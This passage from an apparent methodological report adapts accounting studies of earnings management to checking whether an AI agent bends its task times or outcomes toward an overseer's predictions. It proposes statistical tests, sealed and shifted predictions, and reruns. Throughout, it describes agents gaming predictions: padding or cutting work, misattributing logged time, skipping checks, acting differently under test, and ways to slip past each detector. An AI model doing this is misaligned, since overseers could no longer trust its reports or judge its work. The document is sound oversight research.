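The more negative the correlation, the more the accruals cancel the cash-flow shocks. With the seventh group's pooled figures, the variance of earnings is 64² + 68² − 2 × 0.86 × 64 × 68, or about 1,235, which gives a standard deviation of 35 cents. If the correlation had been −0.73, as in the lowest group, the standard deviation would have been 49 cents. Cheong and Thomas suggest using this kind of calculation to estimate how much earnings would vary without the extra smoothing.

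Some negative correlation between accruals and cash flow would appear without any manipulation. When customers pay late, cash flow falls and accruals rise by the same amount, because the company has already recorded the sale. Errors in measuring cash flow have the same effect. Cheong and Thomas see no reason for either effect to grow with the share price, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculate accruals by subtracting cash flow from earnings. If earnings and cash flow had been unrelated, the correlation would still have been about −0.77 in the lowest group and −0.88 in the highest, close to the pooled figures. So the trend in the correlation mostly repeats the fact that earnings stay steady while cash flows don't.

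Among companies no analyst follows, earnings do vary more when the share price is high, which is a better reason to suspect managers. This suggests that the steadier earnings at companies analysts follow have something to do with the analysts, though those companies may differ in other ways.

The amount of compression is also uncertain. For small errors, each extra cent moves the share price about ten times as far in the highest group as in the lowest, and Cheong and Thomas conclude that managers have compressed errors in the highest group to a tenth of their natural size. But a $65 share normally moves by more cents than a $5 share, which could explain part of the difference. Cash flows suggest less compression. If forecast errors had grown in proportion to cash-flow shocks, their standard deviation in the highest group would be about 15 cents instead of 9.

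A company that smooths its profits regardless of what analysts predict is easier to forecast, but it isn't bending its results to fit the forecasts. Some of the compression also came from changes in the forecasts. Nine months before the end of the quarter, the errors had a standard deviation of 20 cents in the lowest group and 24 cents in the highest, and later forecast revisions removed most of the difference. Cheong and Thomas attribute this to guidance from managers, which changes the forecasts but not the outcome.

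A validator can use task length the way they used the share price. If an overseer's predictions are off by an average of 3 minutes on both half-hour and five-hour tasks, the agent may be adjusting its time on the long ones to match the predictions. An innocent explanation is that a long task has many parts, whose errors partly cancel. If ten similar parts have independent errors, the error on the whole task is only about 3.2 times the error on one part. That would explain errors that grow slowly with task length, but not errors that don't grow at all. Another innocent explanation is that the overseer may know more about long tasks, because people tend to describe them in more detail.

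### Adjustments that point toward the forecast

Smoothing becomes evidence of bending if the adjustments move results toward the prediction. Kasznik (1999), in *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management*, studied managers who publish forecasts of their own company's annual earnings. If the forecast is wrong, investors may sue, and the managers may lose their reputation for accuracy. Kasznik therefore expected managers to raise reported earnings that would otherwise fall below the forecast, lower those that would exceed it, and make larger adjustments when a wrong forecast would harm them more.

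Call, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management*, report that companies that fell short of their own annual forecasts had unusually high accruals. One would expect this if managers were using accruals to close part of each gap. A density test would probably not detect these companies, because they never reached the threshold.

Kasznik's test depends on knowing what a company's accruals would normally be. *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures* quotes a 1995 finding that the usual models signal earnings management too often when companies have extremely good or bad results. A company that misses its forecast has often had an unusual year, so the models may be least reliable in the cases the test depends on. The paper proposes comparing each company with another whose performance was similar.

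Call and colleagues' results show why the direction of the adjustments matters. Companies that issued quarterly forecasts had smaller abnormal accruals, ignoring their sign, than similar companies that issued none, and regular forecasters had smaller ones than less regular forecasters. Companies that issued annual forecasts, the kind Kasznik studied, did not differ from similar non-forecasters. These results are compatible with Kasznik's, who asked which way forecasters adjusted their earnings, not whether they adjusted them more than other companies. Managers who issue forecasts may also have less need to adjust earnings, because they can bring investors' expectations into line with their own.

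An AI agent that predicts its own finishing time is in a similar position to Kasznik's managers. Its log may also record the discretionary part of the work separately, which accountants can only estimate. Suppose a coding agent logs how long it takes to get its code working and how long it then spends on optional checks. On 200 tasks with a predicted time of 30 minutes, the first stage has a standard deviation of 6 minutes, the checks have one of 5 minutes, and their correlation is −0.9. The variance of the total time is

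36 + 25 − 2 × 0.9 × 6 × 5 = 7,

so its standard deviation is 2.6 minutes. If the two stages were unrelated, it would be 7.8.

A fixed time limit could produce the same negative correlation, and so could an agent that tests its code while writing it and has less left to check afterwards. The validator can therefore compare tasks whose first stage took equally long but whose predictions differed. If the first stage took 20 minutes and the agent spent 5 minutes on checks when the prediction was 25 minutes but 10 when it was 30, the agent seems to be adjusting its checks to fill the predicted time. The remaining explanation that doesn't involve bending is that a skilled overseer predicted longer times for the tasks that needed more checks.

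### Counts that are too regular

When predictions are about yes-or-no events, bending can make the number of events vary too little from batch to batch. The error on a single prediction can't be suspiciously small, because the event either happens or doesn't. Suppose an overseer predicts a 30% chance of failure for each of 100 independent tests. If the prediction is right, the number of failures averages 30, with a variance of 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 and a standard deviation of about 4.6. The count should differ from 30 by at least 5 in about a third of such batches.

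Now suppose ten batches have 29, 31, 30, 28, 32, 30, 31, 29, 30 and 33 failures. A chi-square test compares this variation with the expected amount:

X² = Σ(count − 30)² / 21.

The squared differences sum to 21, so X² = 1.0. If the predictions are right and the tests are independent, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom and a mean of 10. The lower tail matters here, although researchers usually look for values that are too large. Only 5% of logs without bending would give a value below 3.94, and only about one in 5,800 would give 1.0 or less.

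The test needs the prediction and outcome for each case, in the order the agent handled them. When predictions differ between cases, the expected count for a batch is the sum of the predicted probabilities, Σp, and the variance of the count is Σp(1 − p). If the overseer's average prediction is wrong, the counts will be too far from their expected values, which can hide their regularity. When all the predictions are equal, the validator can avoid this by measuring differences from the average count in the log instead, which uses one degree of freedom.

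Ten batches are enough to detect strong balancing. If the agent closes half the gap between each batch's natural count and 30, the test has about an 89% chance of giving a value below 3.94. If it closes only a fifth of the gap, the chance is about 20%.

The validator's batches should also match the ones the agent is balancing. Suppose the agent makes exactly 30 of every 100 tests fail, at random places within the hundred. The variance of the failure count is zero if the validator's batches line up with the agent's, but about 10.6, half the variance without bending, if they start halfway through. Shuffling the log before dividing it would remove nearly all of the evidence.

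An agent can pass this test by randomising case by case, like the earlier one that made every predicted probability come true, because its counts vary as much as they would if it weren't bending outcomes. The test detects only an agent that keeps some kind of running total. The models in Gan and colleagues' experiment couldn't see their running totals, but an agent that can read its own log could keep one.

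Very regular counts can also come from using the same tests in every batch. If the agent always fails the same 30 tests and passes the other 70, every batch has exactly 30 failures. An overseer that predicts 30% for every test is then calibrated but can't tell which tests will fail, even though the agent hasn't bent anything. The effect is smaller if half the tests have a 10% chance of failure and half have a 50% chance, which gives a variance of 17 instead of 21. If the tests come in random order from a large pool, the mix varies between batches and an honest agent's variance returns to 21. A problem that makes many tests fail together, such as a server outage, raises the variance and can hide an agent's balancing.

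### Costs that come back later

Some ways of meeting a prediction do harm that shows up in later records. Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, use this to work out which method a company chose. In their example, a company normally has sales of $100 and expenses of $60. Sales fall to $90 for one year, but the managers still want to report the usual profit of $40.

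They could underestimate by $10 how much customers will fail to pay, but the company then has to record that $10 as an extra expense the next year, when the customers don't pay. Or they could cancel $10 of advertising, which in the example costs the company $15 of sales the next year.

| | Profit the year before | Profit in the bad year | Profit the year after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $40 | $30 | $40 | $110 |
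| Lower estimate of unpaid bills | $40 | $40 | $30 | $110 |
| Less advertising | $40 | $40 | $25 | $105 |

Both adjustments reverse in the following year, the first through accruals and the second through cash. Gerakos and colleagues looked for these reversals by comparing companies that researchers suspect of managing earnings with similar companies. They estimated how much of a company's current earnings carried over into the next period. Each figure below is the difference between suspects and the comparison group in the next period's change, per extra dollar of current earnings.

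| Suspects and comparison group | Earnings | Cash part | Accrual part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small annual profit increase without sales growth, compared with one accompanied by sales growth | −0.138 | −0.079 | −0.058 |
| Fourth-quarter earnings that met the forecast or beat it by 1 cent, compared with a miss of 1 or 2 cents | −0.089 | +0.012 | −0.100 |

The annual suspects' earnings reversed through both cash and accruals. For the fourth-quarter suspects, only the accrual reversal was distinguishable from zero. This is plausible, because managers who discover a shortfall late in the quarter have little time to change the business. The split between cash and accruals in the annual data is less certain. Gerakos and colleagues attribute 65% of the adjustment to accruals in their introduction, but their best-fitting model gives 45%.

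The annual result also has an innocent explanation. A company whose profit rises without any growth in sales may have had a one-off gain or a temporary fall in costs. Either effect would fade the next year even if the managers did nothing to the accounts. The fourth-quarter comparison is fairer because the two groups' results are at most 3 cents apart. Gerakos and colleagues also mention a broader objection from the accounting researcher Ray Ball, who doubts that academics can detect manipulation that well-informed auditors miss. His objection is weaker for a validator with full access to an agent's logs.

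For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of an accrual is logging five minutes of one task under the next. The first task then matches its prediction, but the second appears five minutes longer than it was, so overruns tend to follow close matches. The same pattern can appear when the log is accurate. For example, an agent may finish one task on time but leave behind files that it has to clear up before starting the next, making the second task take longer than expected.

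Skipping checks is more like cancelling advertising, because the harm may appear later, as a bug that someone has to repair. Suppose 40 of 200 tasks that finished less than a minute under the predicted time needed a repair within a month, compared with 24 of 200 that finished less than a minute over it. The difference is 8 percentage points, about 2.2 standard errors. To make this comparison, the validator has to know which task caused each repair and wait long enough for bugs to appear.

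An agent that stops as soon as it thinks it is finished could also have more bugs on its shorter tasks, without looking at the prediction. In that case, the repair rate should fall gradually as tasks take longer. To check for this, the validator can make the same comparison between tasks that finished four to five minutes early and those that finished five to six minutes early. A drop that appears only at the predicted time is better evidence of bending.

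Stretching a task usually doesn't lead to later repairs, so a lack of repairs is no evidence that an agent avoided stretching its short tasks.

### Quantities the agent has no reason to move

An overseer with real insight should also be able to predict related quantities that the agent has no reason or no power to change. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built an AI stock analyst and compared it with human analysts, who forecast both earnings and share prices. They chose to compare price forecasts because managers can influence earnings and want to meet analysts' forecasts, whereas insiders have less control over prices.

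Comparing earnings forecasts could have been unfair to the AI, because managers could have adjusted earnings to match the analysts' published forecasts. Managers had not seen the AI's forecasts, which Cao and colleagues produced afterwards from historical data without using the analysts' forecasts. For year-end stock prices from 2001 to 2016, the AI was more accurate than 53.7% of the human forecasts.

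Share prices partly depend on earnings forecasts, because investors react when a company misses one. They are also much harder to predict than earnings, so poor price forecasts don't prove that an analyst's good earnings forecasts came from bending. A fairer comparison uses a quantity about as predictable as the one that may have been bent. Cheong and Thomas compare earnings with sales and find that surprises in sales per share grow with the share price, while surprises in earnings per share barely do. Managers can influence sales too, but analysts and investors pay more attention to earnings.

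An agent's logs may contain several quantities that a validator could use. In the table below, tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

| The overseer predicts | The validator also looks at | Possible sign of bending | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Idle time | More waiting on tasks that needed less time than predicted | A slow server kept the agent waiting |
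| Time | Tokens used | Time follows the prediction more closely than tokens do | Some slow tools use few tokens |
| Cost | Effort, such as the number of tests run | Less effort once a task is about to exceed its predicted cost | Expensive tasks leave less worth testing |
| Score on a test | Quality on similar unscored work | The prediction fits the scored work much better | The overseer learned only from scored work |

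For the last row, a difference in average quality isn't enough to show bending. An agent may put less effort into all unscored work because nothing depends on it, whatever score the overseer predicted. But if the overseer can tell which tasks are hard, the agent should still do worse on the unscored tasks the overseer predicts will go badly. If the predictions correlate at 0.9 with scored results but hardly at all with unscored results on equally varied tasks, the overseer probably has little insight into the agent's ability.

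Which quantity to check also depends on how the agent bends its outcomes. An agent that stretches a 22-minute task to 30 minutes by running extra tests has no idle time, and its token use rises along with its time. Neither idle time nor token use would expose it, but the number of optional tests might. If the agent learns that the validator compares token counts, it may start producing unnecessary text while it waits.

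A validator also has to compare tasks that match their predictions with tasks that don't. Without the small-loss companies for comparison, Dechow and colleagues could have mistaken the high discretionary accruals of small-profit companies for evidence of manipulation. Similarly, an average of six idle minutes on tasks that finish exactly on time is not evidence of padding if the agent also averages six idle minutes on late tasks.

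## Can hiding or shifting the prediction settle the question?

The most direct way to test whether a prediction affects an outcome is to change the prediction and leave everything else alone. Accounting researchers can't do that to analysts' forecasts, but forecasts sometimes change for reasons unrelated to the company. Shore used changes caused by brokerage mergers to measure how earnings respond. A validator can create similar changes by hiding some of an overseer's predictions or altering them at random.

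### Forecasts that change by accident

Some analysts are usually more optimistic than others who cover the same company in the same year. Shore estimated each analyst's habitual optimism from an average of 311 forecasts. For each company that lost analysts in a merger, Shore subtracted the average optimism of everyone covering the company from the average optimism of those who left. This difference is an "instrument", a quantity that changes the forecast and should affect earnings only through the forecast.

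Suppose five analysts forecast 60, 50, 50, 50 and 40 cents, so the consensus is 50. If the most optimistic one loses their job in a merger, the consensus falls to 47.5, although nothing about the company has changed. If the company then earns 2.5 cents less than it otherwise would have, its earnings have followed the forecast one for one. Nobody can see what a single company would otherwise have earned, so Shore compares many companies:

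response = (change in earnings per unit of the leavers' optimism) / (change in forecast per unit of the leavers' optimism).

Forecasts did fall when optimists left and rise when pessimists left. Shore estimates that earnings moved 1.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of change in the forecast, with a standard error of 0.29, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.6. If both changes are in units of the company's own earnings variation, as stated in Shore's main table, this response estimates λ, and the data are compatible with companies closing only half of each gap. The response was 1.09 before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act and 1.00 after it, so it persisted even though the jump at zero earnings disappeared.

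Shore also found no sign that companies respond more to increases in the forecast than to decreases. A symmetric response may leave no jump for a density test to find, because companies could be closing a fixed share of every gap between their results and the forecast. But it could also leave a jump, because a company that always lands one cent above the forecast follows it both up and down.

Pushing near misses over a threshold has nearly the opposite effect. Suppose an agent can save up to 5 minutes on a task, and its natural times are spread evenly, with one task for each whole minute. If every prediction is 30 minutes, it saves 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes on the tasks that would have taken 31 to 35, or 15 minutes in all. If every prediction is 31, it saves the same 15 minutes on the tasks that would have taken 32 to 36. The average time is the same under both predictions, even though the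 agent changes five outcomes in each case. An average response as large as Shore's therefore suggests that companies changed more than their near misses.

Shore has four objections to using bunching as evidence that forecasts affect earnings:

- Scaling and the selection of companies can distort the histogram. This is Durtschi and Easton's argument, which Burgstahler and Chuk dispute.
- Bunching describes only the results close to the threshold.
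- Managers may have guided the forecast instead of adjusting the earnings.
- The size of a bunch doesn't reveal how strongly earnings respond to the forecast.

The merger design largely avoids these problems, but it is less informative about how companies adjust their earnings. The estimated response was 1.42 for accruals and −0.06 for cash flow, which is why Shore attributes the effect to accruals. However, the standard errors were 0.79 and 0.70, so the cash-flow response could be anywhere from about −1.4 to 1.3. Accruals are the most likely explanation, but these figures don't rule out a sizeable change in the business itself.

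The design also assumes that brokerages don't merge because of the prospects of the companies they cover, and that they don't choose which analysts to dismiss based on those prospects. Shore compared 158 analysts who left with 1,575 who stayed and found no significant difference in their optimism or accuracy. Losing an analyst also reduces scrutiny, but this happens whether an optimist or a pessimist leaves, and Shore controlled for the number of analysts. Other effects of losing an optimist are harder to exclude. For example, the share price might fall, and managers might respond to that instead of to the forecast. A validator who randomly chooses which predictions to change doesn't need to make assumptions about why they changed.

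### Sealing some of the predictions

A sealed prediction is recorded before the outcome and hidden from the agent and anyone else who could act on it. The overseer predicts every task, and the validator tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to show or seal the prediction. Because this makes the two groups of tasks similar, the errors in the sealed predictions measure how accurate the overseer is when the agent can't respond to its predictions.

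If the sealed errors have a standard deviation of 6 minutes and the agent halves every gap it can see, the shown errors have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. We can work out how many tasks the validator needs by comparing the natural logarithms of the sample variances in the two groups. If the errors are normally distributed and each group has n tasks, each logarithm has a variance of about 2/(n − 1). The difference between the logarithms therefore has a standard error of √(4/(n − 1)) and an expected value of ln(36/9) = 1.39.

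A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that, the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. So

1.39 = 2.80 × √(4/(n − 1)), which gives n = 1 + 4 × (2.80/1.39)² ≈ 17.3,

or 18 tasks in each group.

That is enough to detect bending this strong, but not to measure it well. Even if the sample standard deviations were exactly 6 and 3, the 95% interval for λ would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. The calculation also assumes normal errors. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, the validator needs about 41 tasks per group, and the usual variance test gives too many false alarms. A safer test shuffles the labels "sealed" and "shown" thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. If showing the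 predictions has no effect, the labels are arbitrary, so this test works for any distribution.

Near-miss pushing barely changes the variance, but the sealed tasks still help detect it because they provide a baseline, whereas a density test has to assume a smooth curve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sealed tasks finish in the first minute after the predicted time, compared with 60 of 1,000 shown tasks, a difference of about 3.3 standard errors. This comparison works even if the honest distribution isn't smooth or the overseer tends to predict slightly too long, because both groups have the same overseer.

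AI safety researchers have also proposed judging a predictor only on answers nobody has read, but for a different reason. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) addresses the risk that a question-answering AI might choose answers that manipulate its readers. In its "counterfactual oracle" design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system grades it once the outcome is known. The AI gets a reward only in those cases, so it has nothing to gain from influencing anyone.

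They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A prediction of 6 that was correct while hidden would be wrong if published, because the profit would become 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The published prediction would have to be 10.5 to come true, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones didn't.

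Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a forecast that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong situation once somebody does. Heitzig proposes that the AI report a range of values that remains correct however readers act on it. For the fictional company, that range would be 6 to 10.5 if readers settle on some value within it. The objection holds when people want to know what will happen after they read the forecast, as a manager planning a schedule does. But a validator wants to know how much the overseer understands about the tasks, and the unread prediction is the right one to grade for that purpose.

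### Shifting the predictions the agent sees

A sealed task shows the agent no prediction, which may affect the agent in ways unrelated to the number. For example, the agent might work more steadily whenever it sees any time estimate. To test whether the number itself matters, the validator can show a shifted prediction on every task, which is the original prediction plus a random amount.

Let p₀ be the overseer's original prediction and u = y* − p₀ its error without bending. A coin toss decides whether the agent sees p₀ + 1 or p₀ − 1. If the agent closes a share λ of the gap to the number it sees, then

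y − p₀ = (1 − λ)u + λ when the shift is +1, and
y − p₀ = (1 − λ)u − λ when the shift is −1.

The coin toss makes u average the same in both groups, so their averages differ by 2λ. With λ = 0.5 the difference is 1 minute, and the remaining variation within each group has a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 3²/n). An 80% chance of a significant result again requires 2.80 standard errors, so

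1 = 2.80 × √(18/n), which gives n = 18 × 2.80² ≈ 141,

or about 140 tasks in each group. It is important to subtract the original prediction first. If the predictions have a variance of 64, as in the earlier examples, the raw task times in each group have a variance of about 73 instead of 9, and the validator would need about 1,150 tasks per group.

The next table gives the number of tasks needed in each group when the unmanaged errors have a standard deviation of 6 minutes.

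| Strength of bending λ | Sealed against shown | Shifted by 1 minute | Shifted by 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 140 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 96 | 1,270 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 710 | 11,400 | 1,270 |

Tripling the shift cuts the number of tasks needed to a ninth, but it also makes the shown predictions less useful for planning and easier for the agent to recognise as wrong. As Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show, random variation reveals the effect of predictions only over the range it covers, so an experiment with one-minute shifts can't reveal what the agent would do if a prediction were 20 minutes too long. They also point out that randomising predictions about people can harm them. Their example is a bank that would have to assign interest rates partly at random. Shifting the predicted time for a coding task by a minute is unlikely to hurt anyone.

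Comparing averages is a poor way to detect near-miss pushing, for the reason given in the example with evenly spread times. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 minutes and the agent can save up to 5 minutes, the two groups' averages differ by only about 0.13 minutes. But the jump should move with the number the agent sees, just as it should follow a change in the rules for credit. If the original prediction is 30 minutes, the jump should appear at 31 on tasks where the agent saw 31, and at 29 where it saw 29.

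For yes-or-no outcomes, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning the whole prediction at random. Half the cases get a prediction of "yes" and half "no", and a chi-squared test checks whether the outcomes differ. If a "no" leads to a success rate of a₀ and a "yes" to a₁, they calculate that each group needs

N = 3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

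cases. With success rates of 30% and 70%, N is 12. With 48% and 52%, it is 1,200. These numbers make the expected result only just significant, so the chance of detecting the effect is about half. For an 80% chance, the validator needs roughly twice as many cases.

They tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that the test detected it only about half the time, even with samples of 100,000. A position on a page is not really a prediction, but the example shows how many cases it can take to detect a weak influence.

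The test can also miss an influence that differs between cases. Suppose an agent tries harder on easy tasks when it sees a "yes", and harder on difficult ones when it sees a "no". The two effects could cancel in the overall success rates. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore say that their test can establish that predictions influence outcomes, but can't rule it out. The shifted design has the same weakness when λ is positive on some tasks and negative on others, although comparing groups of tasks may reveal the influence.

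### Agents that guess the hidden number

Sealing a prediction doesn't help if the agent can work out what it is. Suppose the overseer predicts 3 minutes for each file in a task, and the agent has seen enough predictions to learn the rule. The agent can then close half of the gap between its finishing time and the prediction on sealed tasks too. Errors on sealed and visible tasks will both have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, so the validator will find no bending and conclude that the overseer is twice as precise as it is. The validator can check for this by training a simple model to reproduce the sealed predictions from the information available to the agent. If the model gets within a minute of them, the agent may be able to as well.

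The agent can't guess the result of a coin toss, but it can ignore the shifted number and aim for its own guess of the original. If it guesses correctly, then y − p₀ = (1 − λ)u in both groups, and their averages don't differ. If it aims halfway between the shown number and the original, the expected difference falls from 1 minute to 0.5, and the validator needs about 565 tasks per group instead of 140. An agent that gets credit for matching the original prediction has good reason to aim for it, so credit during the experiment should depend on the number the agent sees.

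Even if the overseer's prediction is hidden, other predictions can influence the agent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that asking an AI what would happen if nobody saw its prediction may not be enough, because other AI systems' predictions could still influence the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn against asking a second AI the same question when the first one's answer is hidden. Suppose a validator seals the overseer's prediction of 30 minutes, but a project manager's software shows the agent an estimate of 31. If the agent works toward 31, the sealed prediction will look accurate because the two predictions are close.

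An agent may also behave differently on tasks it recognises as part of a test. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model generalises when both a sample and the wider population can react to its predictions. In the paper's worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions and the population negates them. An overseer could face a similar problem if the agent cooperates during validation but not afterwards. Mixing sealed and shifted predictions into ordinary work makes this less likely, because the agent has fewer clues about which tasks the validator will examine.

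### Hold-out sets and their cost

Sealed predictions are also useful in medical research. A model that predicts a disease helps doctors decide whom to treat, and the treatment then prevents some of the predicted cases. If researchers later retrain the model on these patients, it will underestimate the risk for similar people. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose withholding the scores of a randomly chosen "hold-out set" of patients and retraining only on them. Retraining on patients who were scored but not treated wouldn't work, because the scores influenced doctors' decisions not to treat them.

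Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has risks of its own, so doctors use the score to help decide who should get it. Patients in the hold-out set get ordinary care, but without the score their doctors will judge less accurately who needs aspirin, and more of these patients will develop pre-eclampsia. A larger hold-out set exposes more patients to this harm but makes the next version of the score more accurate for everybody.

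Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost of a hold-out strategy grows in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N patients. With eight times as many patients, the total cost is four times as large, so the cost per patient halves. The cost per patient doesn't fall for a score that stays biased. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore argue that in many circumstances it would be unethical not to use a hold-out set.

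That is a reasonable argument about the population as a whole, but it doesn't settle what a doctor owes a particular patient. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that doctors should consider any useful score when treating someone, so withholding one may conflict with that patient's interests. They compare three ways of choosing the hold-out set:

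| Who goes without the score | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Individual patients picked at random | Represents the population best | Patients haven't consented |
| Whole hospitals or areas picked at random | Patients in the same place get the same standard of care | Care depends on where people live, and the places may be unusual |
| Volunteers | Patients have consented | Volunteers may differ from other patients |

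Even consent isn't always enough, in their view, if going without the score could seriously harm a patient.

Sealing predictions about an AI agent usually does much less harm, but not always. For example, if people review the agent's code whenever the overseer predicts many errors, sealing those predictions stops the reviews, and more bugs may reach customers. The validator can avoid this by sealing predictions only on copies of tasks whose results nobody will use. If several agents share notes, one that sees a prediction might pass it on, so it is safer to pick whole groups at random and seal the predictions for every agent in a group or for none.

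### Predictions for each course of action

Another remedy leaves the prediction visible but changes what it is about. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections exceeds one half, and distancing always keeps infections low. A forecast above one half leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many, so no probability is correct. But a conditional forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the policymakers decide.

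The conditional forecast works because it can change the policymakers' decision but not what happens after each decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when we know only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only if the condition cuts every connection between the forecast and the outcome. An overseer could predict that a task will take 45 minutes if the agent runs all the optional tests and 25 if it runs none. The agent may choose its tests based on these predictions without making either wrong.

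However, an agent that wants to match the prediction could run all the tests and then wait until 45 minutes have passed. The condition would have to cover waiting and anything else the agent could do to change the time. The agent's reason for choosing an option also matters. If it skips the tests only when the coding has gone badly, those tasks will be slow for a reason that has nothing to do with testing. Finally, as with the manager who chose between two agents, nobody finds out whether the prediction for the rejected option was right. Conditional predictions can therefore remove some of a prediction's influence, but the validator still needs an experiment to check how much is left.

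### Running the same task again

Unlike a company or a patient, an AI agent can often go through the same case again from the same starting point. Gunsilius and colleagues relied on this when they replayed coding agents on parts of a data set. They didn't have to know how an agent searches for results, because they could observe what it does when the data change.

A validator can do the same with predictions by running one copy of the agent on a task with the shown number a minute too high and another copy with it a minute too low. This removes the differences between tasks, which make up most of the variation in the shifted design. Suppose the unmanaged errors have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, as before, but natural times on repeated runs of the same task have one of only 3. If the agent closes half of every gap, its times on repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes,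 and the difference between two runs has one of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1. The expected difference is still 1 minute, so the number of tasks needed is

(2.80 × 2.1/1)² ≈ 35.

That is about 70 runs in total, compared with about 280 when each task runs only once.

Repeated runs with the prediction hidden also give an estimate of each task's unmanaged outcome. If natural times have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the average of nine runs has a standard error of 1 minute. The validator can then tell how much of the overseer's error came from misjudging the task and how much from delays nobody could have predicted. For yes-or-no outcomes, twenty such runs of a test give an estimate of its natural pass rate with a standard error of at most 11 percentage points. If the overseer predicts 90% for tests that the agent passes about half the time when it can't see the prediction, the overseer has no insight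 into those tests.

The main burden of reruns is the agent's time. In some of Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments, an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. They used a small pilot to decide where more runs would add the most precision, which cut the number of reruns by a factor of three to five. A validator could similarly run each task a few times, then concentrate on the kinds of task where the results are still uncertain.

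Their method assumes that the agent behaves stably and accurately reports which analysis it chose. A validator should avoid depending on the agent's reports where possible, for example by having the surrounding software record the times. The reset must also be complete, because notes from an earlier run, files in a shared folder or a service that keeps records of the agent could reveal a prediction that the validator meant to hide. Some tasks, such as negotiating with a customer, can't be repeated. The validator can simulate them, but the agent may notice and behave differently.

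Resetting the agent doesn't remove what it learned in training. If its developers trained it on logs that contained the overseer's predictions, every fresh copy may be able to guess the sealed ones. Running a version from before the overseer existed would avoid this, but that version may be slower or less capable. If it takes longer than the current agent on the same tasks, the validator can't tell from those runs alone whether the current agent has improved or is working toward the predictions.

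## How would one validate an AI overseer step by step?

A validator can combine these tests and experiments into a seven-step procedure. The order matters because some choices are trustworthy only if the validator makes them before seeing any outcomes. Published guidance on testing AI systems helps with several steps, although most of it concerns what a model can do rather than predictions that a model can respond to. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from nine countries and the European Union. It doesn't cover tests of AI agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them. It builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

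### 1. List what the agent can see and move

The validator first lists every route by which the agent could learn the prediction. Besides the task description, these might include a project manager's software, notes from other agents and the logs that developers train the agent on. Leaks are easy to miss. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that researchers discovered only later that error messages in the AgentHarm benchmark contained a folder name from which a model could infer it was in a test.

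The validator also lists everything the agent can change, such as how many checks it runs, when it submits its work and what it writes in the log. For each item, the validator notes how far changing it could move the outcome and what the agent would gain. These notes help the validator decide what to look for later. For example, an agent that can wait but can't work faster can only lengthen tasks, so the missing cases will be early finishes.

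The test that Gower-Winter and Krempl propose can be run before the overseer exists, because it assigns predictions at random and doesn't need a trained model. If an agent's times follow these made-up predictions, the agent is both able and inclined to bend its outcomes. If they don't, the agent may still respond to a real overseer whose predictions it has learned to trust.

### 2. Fix the analysis in advance

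Before looking at any outcomes, the validator writes a plan that specifies the threshold, the bin width, how to count exact matches, which runs to exclude, which groups of tasks to test separately and what result would count as a jump. It also specifies how to measure accuracy and what share of predictions to seal.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. In a simulation testing whether language models' estimates move toward a suggested number, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question, treatment of outliers and other settings. A validator who tries many bin widths and exclusions has similar freedom, and repeating the analysis takes almost no effort.

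The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice and describes it as agreeing on the experiments, and even on a draft of the results report, before starting to set up the model for testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, covers whether the plan was public, carried a timestamp and stated in advance the criteria for excluding tasks.

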